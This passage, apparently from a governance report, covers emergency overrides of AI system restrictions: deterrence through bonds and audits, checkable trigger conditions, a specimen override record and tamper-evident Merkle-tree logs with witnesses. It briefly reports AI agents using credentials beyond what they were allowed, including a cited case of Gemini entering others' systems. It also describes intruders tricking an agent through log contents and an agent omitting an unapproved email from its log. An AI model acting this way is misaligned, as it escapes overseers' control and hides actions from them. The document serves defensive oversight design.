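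It also helps to separate the company's penalty from the officer's, because the company usually gains most from misuse. The company can forfeit a large bond for misuse, while an officer who makes a reasonable mistake keeps her job. She should still be personally answerable for lying in the justification or knowingly exceeding the permitted scope, both of which an honest officer can easily avoid. If she were completely protected, the company could order her to misuse the override without risk to her. Reviewers should judge her by what she could have known at the time. They should not penalize the company heavily for her honest mistakes either, or it will tell its officers never to use the override.

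### Road audits in Indonesia

Economists have tested what happens when officials expect someone to check their work, though no one has run an experiment on overrides of AI systems. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A typical project was worth about $8,900. Olken chose some subdistricts at random and told their villages, after they had received the funding but before construction began, that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

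To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Four short test roads, built under supervision, showed how much material is normally lost without theft.

About 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing in villages without the audit announcement, and 19.2 per cent in villages with it. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. When Olken included culverts and other small works, the gap grew to about 9 percentage points and the result was statistically stronger. Comparing road spending only between villages in the same district and at similar stages of the programme shrank the gap to 4.8 points, a difference that could easily arise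 by chance. The results make a real effect likely, with some doubt about its size.

Multiplying the review rate by 25 thus cut missing spending by roughly 30 per cent, but almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. The rest of the deterrence condition explains why. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most findings concerned procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper tenders. Few of these findings would have supported a prosecution, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main threat was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, Olken estimated that audits brought missing spending down to about 6 per cent.

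Two side effects of audits also matter for the override. Officials who expected an audit gave more project jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check hiring. A company under strict review might relabel an override as routine maintenance. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on Olken's experiment, found that encouraging villagers to monitor the project reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. It argues that credible official monitoring discourages citizens from doing their own. If the auditor and the agency share responsibility for review, each may likewise leave the work to the other, so the parties should name one of the two to lead each review.

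The village results show that increasing *v* has a limited effect when *k* and *c* stay low. They are weak evidence about a company that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars, because village officials handled thousands and had to keep living among the people they had cheated.

### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two in each chosen town, inspecting accounts and building sites. They publish their report and send it to prosecutors and the police. Some towns have been drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses audits from 2006 to 2013 to compare towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Because the lottery chose both groups, the earlier audit was the only systematic difference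 between them.

Towns that had been audited before had about 8 per cent fewer corrupt irregularities. The number of careless ones, such as badly completed documents, did not change measurably. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action (a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor) by 20 per cent. This increase was concentrated in towns that were the seat of a judicial district, which suggests that *c* depends on having someone nearby to act on the findings.

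The 8 per cent figure measures the effect of having gone through an audit. It understates what audits achieve, because the towns in the comparison group also knew that auditors might come. Avis and colleagues think that mayors learned from experience how great the risk was, since they could not know how many lotteries would take place in their term. Mayors also learned from their neighbours. In towns with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. Avis and colleagues also summarise a separate experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that changed the risk directly. The audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

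A company that uses its override once a year has little experience to learn from. The parties could review drills as thoroughly as real uses, so that the company and its officers know what a review is like before they are tempted to misuse the override.

Avis and colleagues also simulated different policies. A 10 per cent rise in the legal costs of corruption reduced it by 9.8 per cent, while a 10 per cent rise in the audit probability reduced it by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors. Severity appears to work nearly as well as certainty here largely because the model multiplies the chance of legal action by its cost, much as Becker's condition does. The results therefore do little to contradict Nagin, and they do not show whether a company would respond more to a second reviewer or to a larger bond.

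### Body cameras in Washington

A trial of police body cameras comes closer to testing what a log does on its own. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock followed 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., for at least seven months after the police department randomly assigned cameras to about half of them. Officers assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the other officers, so most of those with cameras evidently used them.

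The cameras made no detectable difference to behaviour. Officers with cameras used force 74 more times a year per 1,000 officers, but the margin of error ran from about 97 fewer to 245 more. The results for civilian complaints were just as inconclusive. The trial is also a rough check on over-deterrence, since officers who feared the recordings might have avoided discretionary work such as arrests for disorderly conduct. The camera group made somewhat fewer of these arrests, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

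Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras, or bystanders' phones may already have had any effect that recording can have. Officers without cameras also often worked with colleagues who wore them, which could have hidden a difference between the groups, but use of force and complaints did not change across the department when cameras were introduced.

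Another explanation is that hardly anyone watches the footage. According to Vital City, a New York policy journal, even a very diligent monitor in the largest US police department can review only a couple of thousand of the nearly five million videos officers record each year. That is about 1 in 2,500. With *v* at 0.0004 and the other numbers from the original example, the expected penalty for misuse is 0.06, compared with a gain of 100. The real chance of review is higher for serious misconduct, because a complaint or a shooting leads investigators to the recording. Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, which describes a trial of automated review, suggests that the shortage of reviewers may partly explain why studies of cameras disagree.

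Some evidence suggests that full review changes behaviour. Police in Aurora, Colorado, used AI software to examine every minute of their footage, and The Denver Post reported that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent among 220 officers over six months. The figure comes from the executive summary of a study by outside researchers. It measures how officers spoke, which is easier to change than how often they use force. The city later let the contract lapse.

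The Washington trial suggests we shouldn't expect much from recording alone, but overrides are easier to review than police work. An officer's camera produces hundreds of videos a year, nearly all uneventful, while an override produces only a handful of records, each marking an unusual event, so reviewers can spend days on each one.

### Choosing a penalty for the duty officer's company

The gain from misuse differs for each of the three actions. Suspending the service costs the company revenue, so a modest penalty is enough to deter misuse. If the company restores an earlier version of the model to escape a restriction, and reviewers reverse the change the next day, the company benefits for only a day. Fast review therefore reduces *G* as well as the harm, and the parties should set a deadline for it.

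Lifting the restriction on malicious code is the hardest case. Suppose a customer would secretly pay $4 million for one night's unrestricted use. Suppose also that reviewers examine every override, recognise 30 per cent of misuses in staged tests, and sanction half of those they recognise. The sanction must then exceed about $27 million to make misuse unprofitable. Since the true recognition rate might be as low as 17 per cent, a cautious designer would ask for at least $47 million, perhaps as a $50 million bond.

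The parties can reduce the bond by improving the review. If reviewers recognised 60 per cent of misuses, a bond of about $13 million would be enough. The same bond would be enough if the company automatically forfeited the money whenever reviewers found deliberate misuse, which would raise *c* from 0.5 to 1. Withdrawing the override would be a poor substitute, because in the earlier example an override that needed to replace only one missing answer prevented $400,000 of damage a year, and much of that damage might fall on other people. If the company cannot post a large enough bond and the parties cannot make the review more reliable, lifting this restriction should again require prior consent.

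## Define the emergency and the contents of the override record

A bond deters the company only if reviewers can tell misuse from proper use, which depends on how the parties defined an emergency. If the rule lets the duty officer act alone "in a serious security emergency", almost any security problem qualifies, and a reviewer who disagrees has only her own opinion against the officer's. The parties need a trigger, a set of conditions for using the override that someone else can check afterward from the records.

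### A trigger that a reviewer can test

For action (c), lifting the rule against analysing malicious code, the trigger might read:

1. Two monitoring systems that use separate data report an intrusion on the company's servers.
2. The duty officer has phoned and paged both the auditor and the agency, and neither has answered within ten minutes.
3. No less intrusive step would contain the attack.
4. The officer lifts the rule only for named members of the incident team, and for at most four hours.

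Condition 1 requires alarms rather than an actual attack, because the officer can see the alarms but may learn only later whether an attack was really under way. If the alarms prove false, she has still followed the rule. The company could exploit this by setting off its own alarms, so at least one of the two systems should report directly to the auditor.

Requiring two alarms makes a false emergency much less likely. Suppose attacks happen on one night in 1,000, and each system detects 90 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm on one night in 100. When one system's alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 8 per cent. When both sound, it is about 89 per cent, provided that their errors are independent. However, both alarms would sound in only 81 per cent of attacks, so the officer would have to wait for consent in the rest.

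Phone and paging records can confirm condition 2. A refusal counts as an answer. Ten minutes may be too long to wait if the intruders are destroying data, so the parties could let the officer act sooner once she has placed the calls, as long as she records how fast the damage was growing.

Condition 3 takes more judgement. To make it easier to check, the parties can list milder steps in advance, such as disconnecting the affected server or using the team's ordinary analysis tools. They can then require the officer to say why each would have failed. Suspending the service belongs on the list too, although it isn't always milder for the hospital that relies on the model.

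### Limits on scope and time

The override should expire automatically after four hours. Otherwise the rule stays lifted until someone remembers to restore it, and the company has little reason to remember. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that stands between AI agents and a company's cloud servers and creates a temporary credential for each approved change. In the prototype, credentials for one platform expired after 60 seconds, but the minimum on Amazon's cloud service was 900 seconds. The parties should find out the shortest period their systems support before they write a limit into the rule. If the officer needs more than four hours, she should have to ask for consent again, since somebody will probably be awake by then.

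The type of emergency can also determine the scope. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes this for hospital patients whose consent is unavailable. Sensors measure the patient's heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, and fixed rules classify the readings as one or more named emergencies, such as cardiac arrest. A table lists the categories of record relevant to each emergency. An outside authority checks the request, which includes a hash of the readings, and issues a signed token specifying the doctor, the patient, the permitted categories and a period of validity. The system then releases only records in those categories.

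In a simulation of six emergencies, the system withheld between 78 and 95.5 per cent of each patient's record. For trauma, it released 110 of 500 items. But the records were synthetic, and their labels came from the same table that decided what to release. The simulation therefore shows that the filter works, but not whether it would have withheld something a doctor needed. The design also requires contact with the outside authority, which may not be possible in an emergency.

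The three parties can adopt the table without adopting the outside authority. If the alarms indicate malicious code on a server, the officer may suspend the service or lift the rule on analysing such code. If they indicate that someone has altered the model, she may suspend the service or restore an approved version, but may not lift any restriction. No table will cover every emergency, so for anything unlisted she may only suspend the service.

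### A specimen record

The record has to let a reviewer check each condition of the trigger. The table compares a good record of the override at 3.10 with a poor record of the same event.

| Field | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Person and role | Ruth Hallam, duty officer on shift, acting alone. Signed with my own key. | Duty team |
| Time | Sunday 14 March 2027. Alarms at 02.58, override in effect at 03.10 (UTC). | Overnight |
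| Exact action | Lifted rule 14 (no analysis of malicious code) on model version 6.2. Changed no other setting. | Adjusted safety settings |
| Scope | Three accounts on the incident team, listed by name. Only for the program found on servers 31 and 32. | As required |
| Evidence seen | Alarms 4471 (file changes) and 4473 (network traffic). An unknown program was encrypting about 200 files a minute. Hashes of the program and both alarm reports attached. | Ongoing attack |
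| Attempts to get consent | Phoned and paged the auditor at 03.00 and 03.05, and the agency at 03.00 and 03.06. No answer by 03.10. | Not practical |
| Alternatives rejected | Disconnected server 31 at 03.02, but the program appeared on server 32 at 03.04. Ordinary analysis tools gave no result by 03.08. Suspending the service would not stop a program running on the storage servers. | None suitable |
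| What I don't know | How the intruders got in, and whether they copied customer data. | (blank) |
| Expiry | Automatic at 07.10. I will restore the rule sooner if we stop the program. | When resolved |
| Added later | 04.40: restored the rule at 04.25, after the team had stopped the program. Correction: it had reached three servers, not two. | (blank) |

With the good record, the auditor can look up both alarms, ask the phone company about the calls, and compare the list of accounts with the people who used the model. If Hallam invented the attack, she would have had to forge evidence in several places, some outside the company's control. The poor record may be true, but it would read the same if the company had lifted the rule for the customer who was secretly paying $4 million, and nothing in it could prove the officer wrong.

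Hallam also explains why she did not choose milder steps and states what she did not know. Those entries protect her if the reviewers later learn facts she could not have known at 3.10. Some evidence may be too sensitive to show every reviewer, so the log may have to hide parts of the record while keeping them checkable.

### When the exception becomes routine

Even good records are useless if there are too many to review. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's patient record system, which let staff go beyond their normal permissions if they gave a reason. They found that staff did this too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons were stock phrases or otherwise uninformative, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse.

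Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, report self-authorised access to 54 per cent of 99,352 patients' records in a single month, with more than 295,000 log entries. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each entry, the hospital would need about 150 people doing nothing else. A simulation of a fictional hospital in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* likewise found that a complete audit would be infeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

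Most of this access was probably legitimate, because clinicians' work often did not fit the permissions attached to their job titles. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons to start working out how staff could get the same information without an exception. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access control should follow the process of care. The Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14* describes one way to do this, called "decision-based" access control. A decision to treat a patient opens that patient's record, and the clinician's role determines which decisions she can make. The simulation suggested that switching to this method would probably reduce the auditing burden and save staff time.

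The same applies to an AI system. If the duty officer lifts the malicious code rule thirty times a year for the same incident team, and reviewers find nearly every use proper, the other parties should give the team an ordinary permission. The company would still log the team's work, but reviewers could concentrate on unusual uses. A practical rule is to reconsider the permissions whenever the same kind of override happens more than three times in a quarter.

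Frequent use of an override doesn't by itself justify a new permission. A company that wanted to get rid of a restriction could override it every week, then argue that the practice had become normal. A new permission therefore needs the other parties' consent, which they should give only after reviewing the earlier uses.

### Reason codes or free text?

Fixed reasons are quick to choose and easy to count, but they give a reviewer little information. *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes a Portuguese hospital where staff outside an authorised group had to override a restriction to open genetic reports. They could pick one of two fixed reasons or write their own. Staff made 3,071 such overrides between May 2009 and December 2012. They chose urgency in 40 per cent of cases, said they belonged or should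 belong to the authorised group in 27 per cent, and wrote something else in 33 per cent.

The free text was more useful. In about half of these entries, the user claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have requested the test, which suggests that the authorised group was too narrow. About nine in ten attempts to open the reports came from users outside the group, so here, too, the exception had become normal.

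Free text can become a stock phrase as well. One of the three heaviest users typed 124 times that he or she had requested the test. Another chose the same fixed reason for all 131 overrides. Six entries in the log were empty, even though the system was supposed to require a reason. Ferreira and colleagues suggested offering a text box instead of fixed options, but their data show that this would not stop people repeating themselves.

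The duty officer's record is better if it combines fixed fields with free text. She selects the trigger condition she is relying on, which lets reviewers count and compare uses. She then has to attach the alarm reports, name the accounts, and write a few sentences about anything the form does not cover. The system should reject empty fields, and reviewers should look more closely at any record with text copied from an earlier one.

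The parties also have to decide when she writes all this. A reason written before the act cannot be tailored to what happened next, and having to give one may make people stop and think. In the Portuguese hospital, users abandoned 45 per cent of their unauthorised attempts after a warning. That figure probably overstates the warning's effect, because 93 per cent of these users closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline, and Ferreira and colleagues suspected that some of them tried again. Staff there always gave their reasons beforehand, so the study can't show whether reasons completed afterwards would have been better or worse.

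The officer may not have time to write out her reasons before acting. At 200 files a minute, she would lose another 1,000 while filling in a five-minute form. Reasons written afterwards can be fuller and more accurate, but the company's lawyers will have had time to revise them in its favour. The parties can ask for a short statement before the act, which the officer can finish in under a minute if the system fills in her name, the time and the alarm numbers. She must then add a full account within 24 hours, without replacing the original. Reviewers can compare the two, and any important reason that appears only in the later version needs an explanation. If no full account arrives by the deadline, the override should count as unjustified.

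### AI agents and override credentials

The design by He and Yu reserves break-glass credentials for human operators. This rules out letting an AI agent use the override, which the company may want because an agent watching the alarms could act within seconds at any hour. Agents hold no credentials that could change the live system. They can only propose changes, and the broker carries out those that have a valid certificate from a separate checking system. In an emergency, an operator signs a request, and the broker checks the signature and whether the emergency policy allows the change. Every use of the override raises an alert and goes into the log.

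He and Yu's proof that an agent cannot bypass the broker assumes that agents have no access to break-glass credentials. They report that their prototype blocked all 1,000 test cases in each of nine scenarios, such as reused certificates and requests that did not match what the certificate allowed. But they were testing their own product, and none of the scenarios gave an agent a break-glass credential. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a companion paper on the checking system, argues that emergency operations should still go through that system, with narrow scope, short-lived certificates and a compulsory replay afterwards.

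The restriction to humans makes sense for action (c) in particular. An agent reads log files and messages that intruders may have written, so an intruder might trick it into lifting the rule that was blocking him. An agent also has no job to lose. The risk to the company's bond would still provide some deterrence, but the company could blame a software error for a decision it wanted.

An instruction is not enough to keep credentials away from agents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes three incidents in which Google's Gemini model entered protected systems belonging to others. In one case it guessed a password, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but by then it had already gotten in. The duty officer's key should therefore be stored in a physical device that she has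 to touch, so an agent that finds her password still cannot use the override.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out rules for judging agents that use a colleague's access token without permission. Under these rules, a real deadline and an unreachable user do not excuse the agent, even if it tells the user afterwards. The duty officer may act in a similar emergency only because the other parties authorized her in advance.

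An agent could still save the officer time by collecting the alarm reports, phoning the auditor and drafting the record, leaving her to check the evidence and decide. The record should state which parts the software drafted and what she checked herself, or reviewers may hold her to reasons she never read. For emergencies that last only seconds, all three parties can agree beforehand on an automatic rule, such as suspending the service when both monitoring systems report that someone has altered the model. The software then needs no override credential, because it is carrying out a decision they have already made.

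## Build a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Ruth Hallam's record of the override at 3.10 helps reviewers only if nobody can change it unnoticed. If the record is in an ordinary file on the company's server, an administrator could change the times of her phone calls or delete the record before the auditor reads it. A tamper-evident log would let the auditor and the agency detect this, but it would not prevent it, because whoever controls a server can change what is on it.

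### A chain of hashes

The simplest method links each entry to the one before. When the system adds an entry, it hashes the new entry together with the previous hash:

*h*₁ = hash(entry 1)

*h*₂ = hash(*h*₁, entry 2)

*h*₃ = hash(*h*₂, entry 3)

If the administrator edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one that went into *h*₃. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, also gives each entry a sequence number, so the checking software can report gaps.

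Changing the last entry in a chain breaks no link, because nothing follows it. An administrator with full control can also edit entry 2 and recompute every later hash, so the chain still passes every check. *aiAuthZ* notes that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere.

The auditor could keep that copy, but to check a single old entry she would have to recompute every later link. For the first of a million entries, that means fetching at least a million hashes, or 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

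### Eight entries in a tree

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. With eight entries the tree looks like this, where *a* is the hash of entry 1 and *ab* is the hash of *a* and *b* together:

```
                   root
               /          \
          abcd              efgh
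         /    \            /    \
       ab      cd        ef      gh
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Suppose that Hallam's record is entry 6 and that the auditor already holds the root. To prove that the record is in the log, the company sends her the record and three hashes: *e*, *gh* and *abcd*. She hashes the record to get *f*, and then combines

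1. *e* and *f* to get *ef*;
2. *ef* and *gh* to get *efgh*;
3. *abcd* and *efgh* to get the root.

If her result matches the root she holds, the log contains the record exactly as the company sent it. If the company had changed even one digit in the recorded time of a phone call, *f* and every hash above it would be different. The short list of hashes she used is called an inclusion proof.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings turn one entry into 1,048,576, so a proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

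Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) specify a tree of this kind for the web in *Certificate Transparency*. They add one prefix to each entry before hashing it and a different prefix to each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

The auditor should keep the proof together with the record. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) uses such proofs as receipts in a logging scheme for smart devices. When two devices interact, one can keep a receipt from a trusted notary and later use it to prove that the event happened, even if someone destroys the other device's log.

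### Signed heads and consistency proofs

The company could still deny that the root came from its log, so the log's operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The auditor and the agency save the result, called a signed tree head.

The root changes whenever the log grows, so they also need a way to check a new head against an old one. Suppose the auditor saved the head when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends her *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. She combines *abcd* with *ef*, which must give the six-entry root she saved. She then combines *ef* with *gh* to get *efgh*, and *abcd* with *efgh* to get the new root. Because *abcd* and *ef* appear in both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the company had altered Hallam's record after she saved the old head, no value of *ef* would produce both roots. A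 consistency proof like this needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries.

A record is protected only once someone outside the company has saved a head that covers it. If the operator issued heads once a day, an administrator could have most of a day to rewrite the record. The operator should issue a new head for every override and send it immediately to the auditor's and the agency's servers, which can store it even when no staff are on duty.

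### Split views and how witnesses stop them

These checks compare the log only with its own earlier versions, so a dishonest operator can pass them by keeping two logs, an attack called a split view. For example, if the override works only after a control device has checked that the log contains Hallam's record, the company could show the device a log with the record and the auditor a log without it. Both logs would have valid signatures and consistency proofs.

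Comparing heads exposes an operator who shows different logs to different people. If two heads list the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has signed contradictory statements, which Laurie and colleagues treat as cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. They wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange heads, but left the method to another document. The auditor and the agency could easily exchange heads every night. Including the control device is harder, because it sits in the company's data centre and the company may control its only outside connection.

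Witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last head they signed, solve this problem. When the operator presents a new head, a witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. The device accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. The *tlog cosignature* specification for these signatures recommends this check to anyone relying on an inclusion proof. Witnesses see hashes rather than records, so a university or a standards body could serve as one without learning anything about the attack.

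One witness's signature is not enough to rule out a split view, according to a discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project. It means only that nobody has shown this witness a conflicting version. The witness's first signature means even less, because the witness has nothing to compare the head with.

Suppose a log has *n* witnesses and everyone requires signatures from *k* of them. Two conflicting versions of the log then need 2*k* signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one version, so *n* honest witnesses would provide at most *n* signatures. At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must therefore collude by signing both versions, and the operator must cheat too.

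| Witnesses (*n*) | Signatures required (*k*) | Witnesses who must collude | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, the operator can show one version to two witnesses and another to the remaining two, even if all four are honest. Raising *k* makes collusion harder, but it also means that fewer missing witnesses are enough to block the log, which matters if an emergency override depends on it. Seven witnesses with five required signatures seems reasonable, provided the witnesses do not share an owner or a hosting company.

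The count is also valid only if everyone uses the same list of witnesses. If the device and the auditor trusted separate groups, the operator could show each group a completely different tree, according to another message on Sigsum's mailing list.

Witnesses don't stop an operator from delaying what a reader sees. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an operator who has six valid heads signed but gives a reader only the first three, which hides a damaging entry from the reader for a long time. The remedy is to require newly timestamped heads at a regular interval, such as every ten minutes, even when nothing has happened. The auditor's software can then raise an alarm when one doesn't arrive.

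### Certificate Transparency and the promise to log

The main deployed example is Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate tells a browser which cryptographic key belongs to the site, and hundreds of certificate authorities can issue one for almost any site. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to enter their certificates in public logs, where monitors look for ones that the website's owner never ordered. Monitors found several false certificates from the authority Symantec this way, and Google later announced a plan to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

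When a certificate authority submits a certificate to a log, the log's operator immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. Major browsers require such promises from two different logs before they accept a certificate, but they do not check that the certificate was added. A dishonest operator can sign the promise and never add the certificate, and monitors who read the log will find nothing wrong. Anyone who holds the promise can prove the breach by asking for an inclusion proof after the deadline, but in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) found no browser that asks for one. One reason is privacy, since the request would tell the operator which site the user had visited.

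Treitz examined the consequences with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that there are none. Assuming that nobody can break the hashes or signatures, Treitz checked whether the system can identify everyone who caused a browser to accept a false certificate, without blaming anyone innocent.

Ordinary Certificate Transparency passes this test only if the operators of the logs and the monitor are honest. A corrupt authority can escape detection by working with a corrupt log operator, who hides the certificate from the monitor. Chrome partly remedies this by having users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they receive, so that Google's monitor can look for missing entries. This removes the need to trust the log operators, but only for the certificates Google checks, and only if Google runs its monitor honestly.

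Exchanging tree heads gave a weaker result. It exposes an operator who keeps two versions of a log, but a head does not contain the false certificate, so the monitor cannot tell whether an authority was also at fault. The auditor of the override should therefore receive Hallam's signed record as well as the head. With the head alone, she could prove that the operator had cheated but would not know what the operator was hiding.

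Random checks also work poorly for overrides, because a company may hide only one. If Google checks each use of a false certificate with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, a criminal who deceives 100 visitors has a 63 per cent chance of being caught. At the same rate, a company that hides a single override has a 1 per cent chance, so the auditor should check every promise.

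A log that receives four overrides a year can add each record immediately and return an inclusion proof, which is simpler than promising to add the record later. Web logs add certificates in batches because that is convenient when tens of millions arrive each day. The web may also be moving away from separate promises. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate with the public logging built in.

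In the formal analysis, Treitz assumes that the monitor knows the truth. This is realistic when a bank looks for certificates it never ordered, but the auditor does not know whether Hallam really faced an attack. The parties can therefore use the results to find hidden overrides, but not to recognise misuse.

### What logging costs

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI agents, which can take thousands of actions in a single task. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs each action with the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It chains the entries, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, and copies a hash derived from each root to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls.

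In their tests, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds per event, not the 48 given in the paper's abstract, which is the total. At this rate, recording a million actions would take about 48 seconds of computing time and half a gigabyte of storage. Every hundredth event takes longer because the recorder has to build the tree and sign a transaction, so the slowest 1 per cent of events took about 30 milliseconds or more.

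*AuditWeave* (2026), which measures a similar system, reports logging about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each. It reports that this is 93 times as long as a version without protection takes, but that version only adds items to a list in memory. Both times are negligible compared with the time an AI model takes to answer a question, so logging is fast enough for the parties to record every privileged command on the system as well as the overrides.

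Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the last entry. Adding the Merkle trees caught all ten. Neither method detected a second, forked version of the log, but comparing it with the hashes on the blockchain exposed it every time. These results mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics implies, because the team chose the attacks and ran them on synthetic logs.

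### Who should run the log?

A public log lets outsiders check the company, the auditor and the agency, any of whom might want to hide an embarrassing override. Publishing everything works for certificates, which websites show to every visitor anyway. Hallam's record lists the servers that intruders had reached and what the defenders didn't know, so publishing it in full could help the next attacker. The parties could instead publish only the tree heads. Customers could not read the entries, but if a record later came up in court, they could check that it was the one logged in March.

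A log run by the three parties themselves keeps the records private and can respond immediately. IETF's *CLL* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, describes a log whose operator also writes the entries, while witnesses check each new head and keep or countersign it. The company could operate such a log, with the auditor and the agency as two of the witnesses. Both should also store full copies, since a lost record cannot be recovered from its hash. All three might still agree to rewrite the log, for instance after an override that embarrassed the agency as much as the company. Outside witnesses make such a rewrite much harder.

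The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties cannot agree on any neutral organisation. Once the log's operator has copied a hash there, anyone who has the record and its proof can check them, even if the operator has gone out of business. Storing only a hash for each batch weakens Koisser and Sadeghi's objections to using blockchains for device logs, which are that public ones are slow and expensive and private ones multiply the storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that each copy would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum network and a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the fees they assumed, copying a hash every hour would cost about $60,000 a year on the main network and $20 on the cheaper one.

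Copying hashes on a fixed schedule matters more for emergency overrides than for a busy AI agent, because overrides are rare. At four overrides a year, a recorder that copied a hash only after every 100 would take 25 years to make its first copy. The operator can also delay copying, so somebody has to watch for missing copies. A network failure during the emergency would delay the copy too.

The three parties in the example have already agreed to share control of the model, so they can presumably agree on witnesses too. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for organisations that have chosen an auditor in advance. The best choice is probably a log run by the three parties with outside witnesses, plus an hourly copy on the cheaper network if the public has reason to distrust all three. The parties also have to decide who controls the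 machines, because an override that reached them could stop the log.

### What the log cannot show

An intact log may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log for March is signed and chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four.

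Zhao proves that no check on the log alone could have revealed the fourth email. The log would be identical whether the agent sent only the three approved emails or also sent an unapproved one and left it out, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases. Signatures and witnesses do not help, because they cover only the entries that the firm submitted. Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues left out or invented 28 entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

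The auditor therefore needs a second record that the company does not write. For action (c), the servers that run the model could send her a list of every change to the model's restrictions directly. A change with no matching entry in the company's log would disprove the company's claim that it logs every override. Confirming the claim is harder, because she must also know that no change can bypass those servers. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean misuse. In the email example, a person using the same account may have sent the fourth message. The parties can also make an override impossible until its log entry exists.

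The log also preserves any false statements entered in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that once an attacker fully controls a machine, nobody can trust the new entries it writes, although the older ones remain protected. An override is most likely when intruders are inside the company's systems, which is another reason to check Hallam's account against records held elsewhere.

Finally, somebody has to read the entries. Laurie and colleagues say that logs do not detect false certificates and that website owners have to look for them. Treitz considers a monitor that receives a false certificate and "sleeps" on it. Under the existing rules, nobody else can tell whether the monitor ignored the certificate or never received it. Treitz suggests having the monitor sign a receipt for what it has seen. The auditor could likewise sign for each override record, and the log could store her signature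 where the agency would see it. She could not then claim that the record never reached her, though she could still sign for it without reading it.

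## Make the log entry a condition of the action

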